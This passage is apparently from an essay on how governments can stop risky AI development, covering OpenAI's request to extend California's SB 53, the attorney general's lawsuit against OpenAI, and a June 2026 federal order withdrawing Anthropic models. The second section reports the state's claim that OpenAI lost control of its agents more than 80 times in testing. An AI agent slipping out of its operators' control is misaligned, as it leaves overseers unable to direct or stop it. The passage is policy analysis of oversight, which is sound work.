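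In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an AI executive who thinks the expense of complying could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the rules might still be needed. Mandatory monitoring would make it easier to find out whether a developer had kept a promise to stop a run, even if it didn't require anyone to stop.

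California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. The heading of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the state, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

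OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office on safety standards (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The court has not yet decided whether the accusations are true.

When a developer breaks its framework, SB 53 lets the attorney general ask only for a fine. The older laws also let him seek a court order, and in this case he has asked for one requiring OpenAI to stop its risky activities. This is a big advantage for the state, because such an order could restrict tests and training runs directly, and OpenAI could not avoid it by editing its framework. But the state has to wait for harm or a serious threat and then persuade a judge, and a research run would normally end long before the case did.

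### The federal order of June 2026

The federal government has acted much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) covers the launch and suspension of one of them, Mythos 5.

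The order shows that a government can overrule a leading developer. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best products, and neither its board nor its published policy played any part in the decision.

But it is a poor model for a stopping rule, because Anthropic had no published rule specifying what would trigger a withdrawal or end it. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, a law against building works because people know about it before they build. A developer can't plan a training run around an order it can't foresee, and its rivals can't count on the government to issue the same order to everyone.

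Unpredictable orders could also make developers less candid about alarming test results. Anthropic's old promise to pause may have had the same effect, although the company at least knew which finding would require a pause.

The order also concerned who could access the models. It did not require Anthropic to end a training run or switch off its research agents, and a model that customers can't use may still help build its successor. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to enact would apply to that use, and developers would know its length before they began training.
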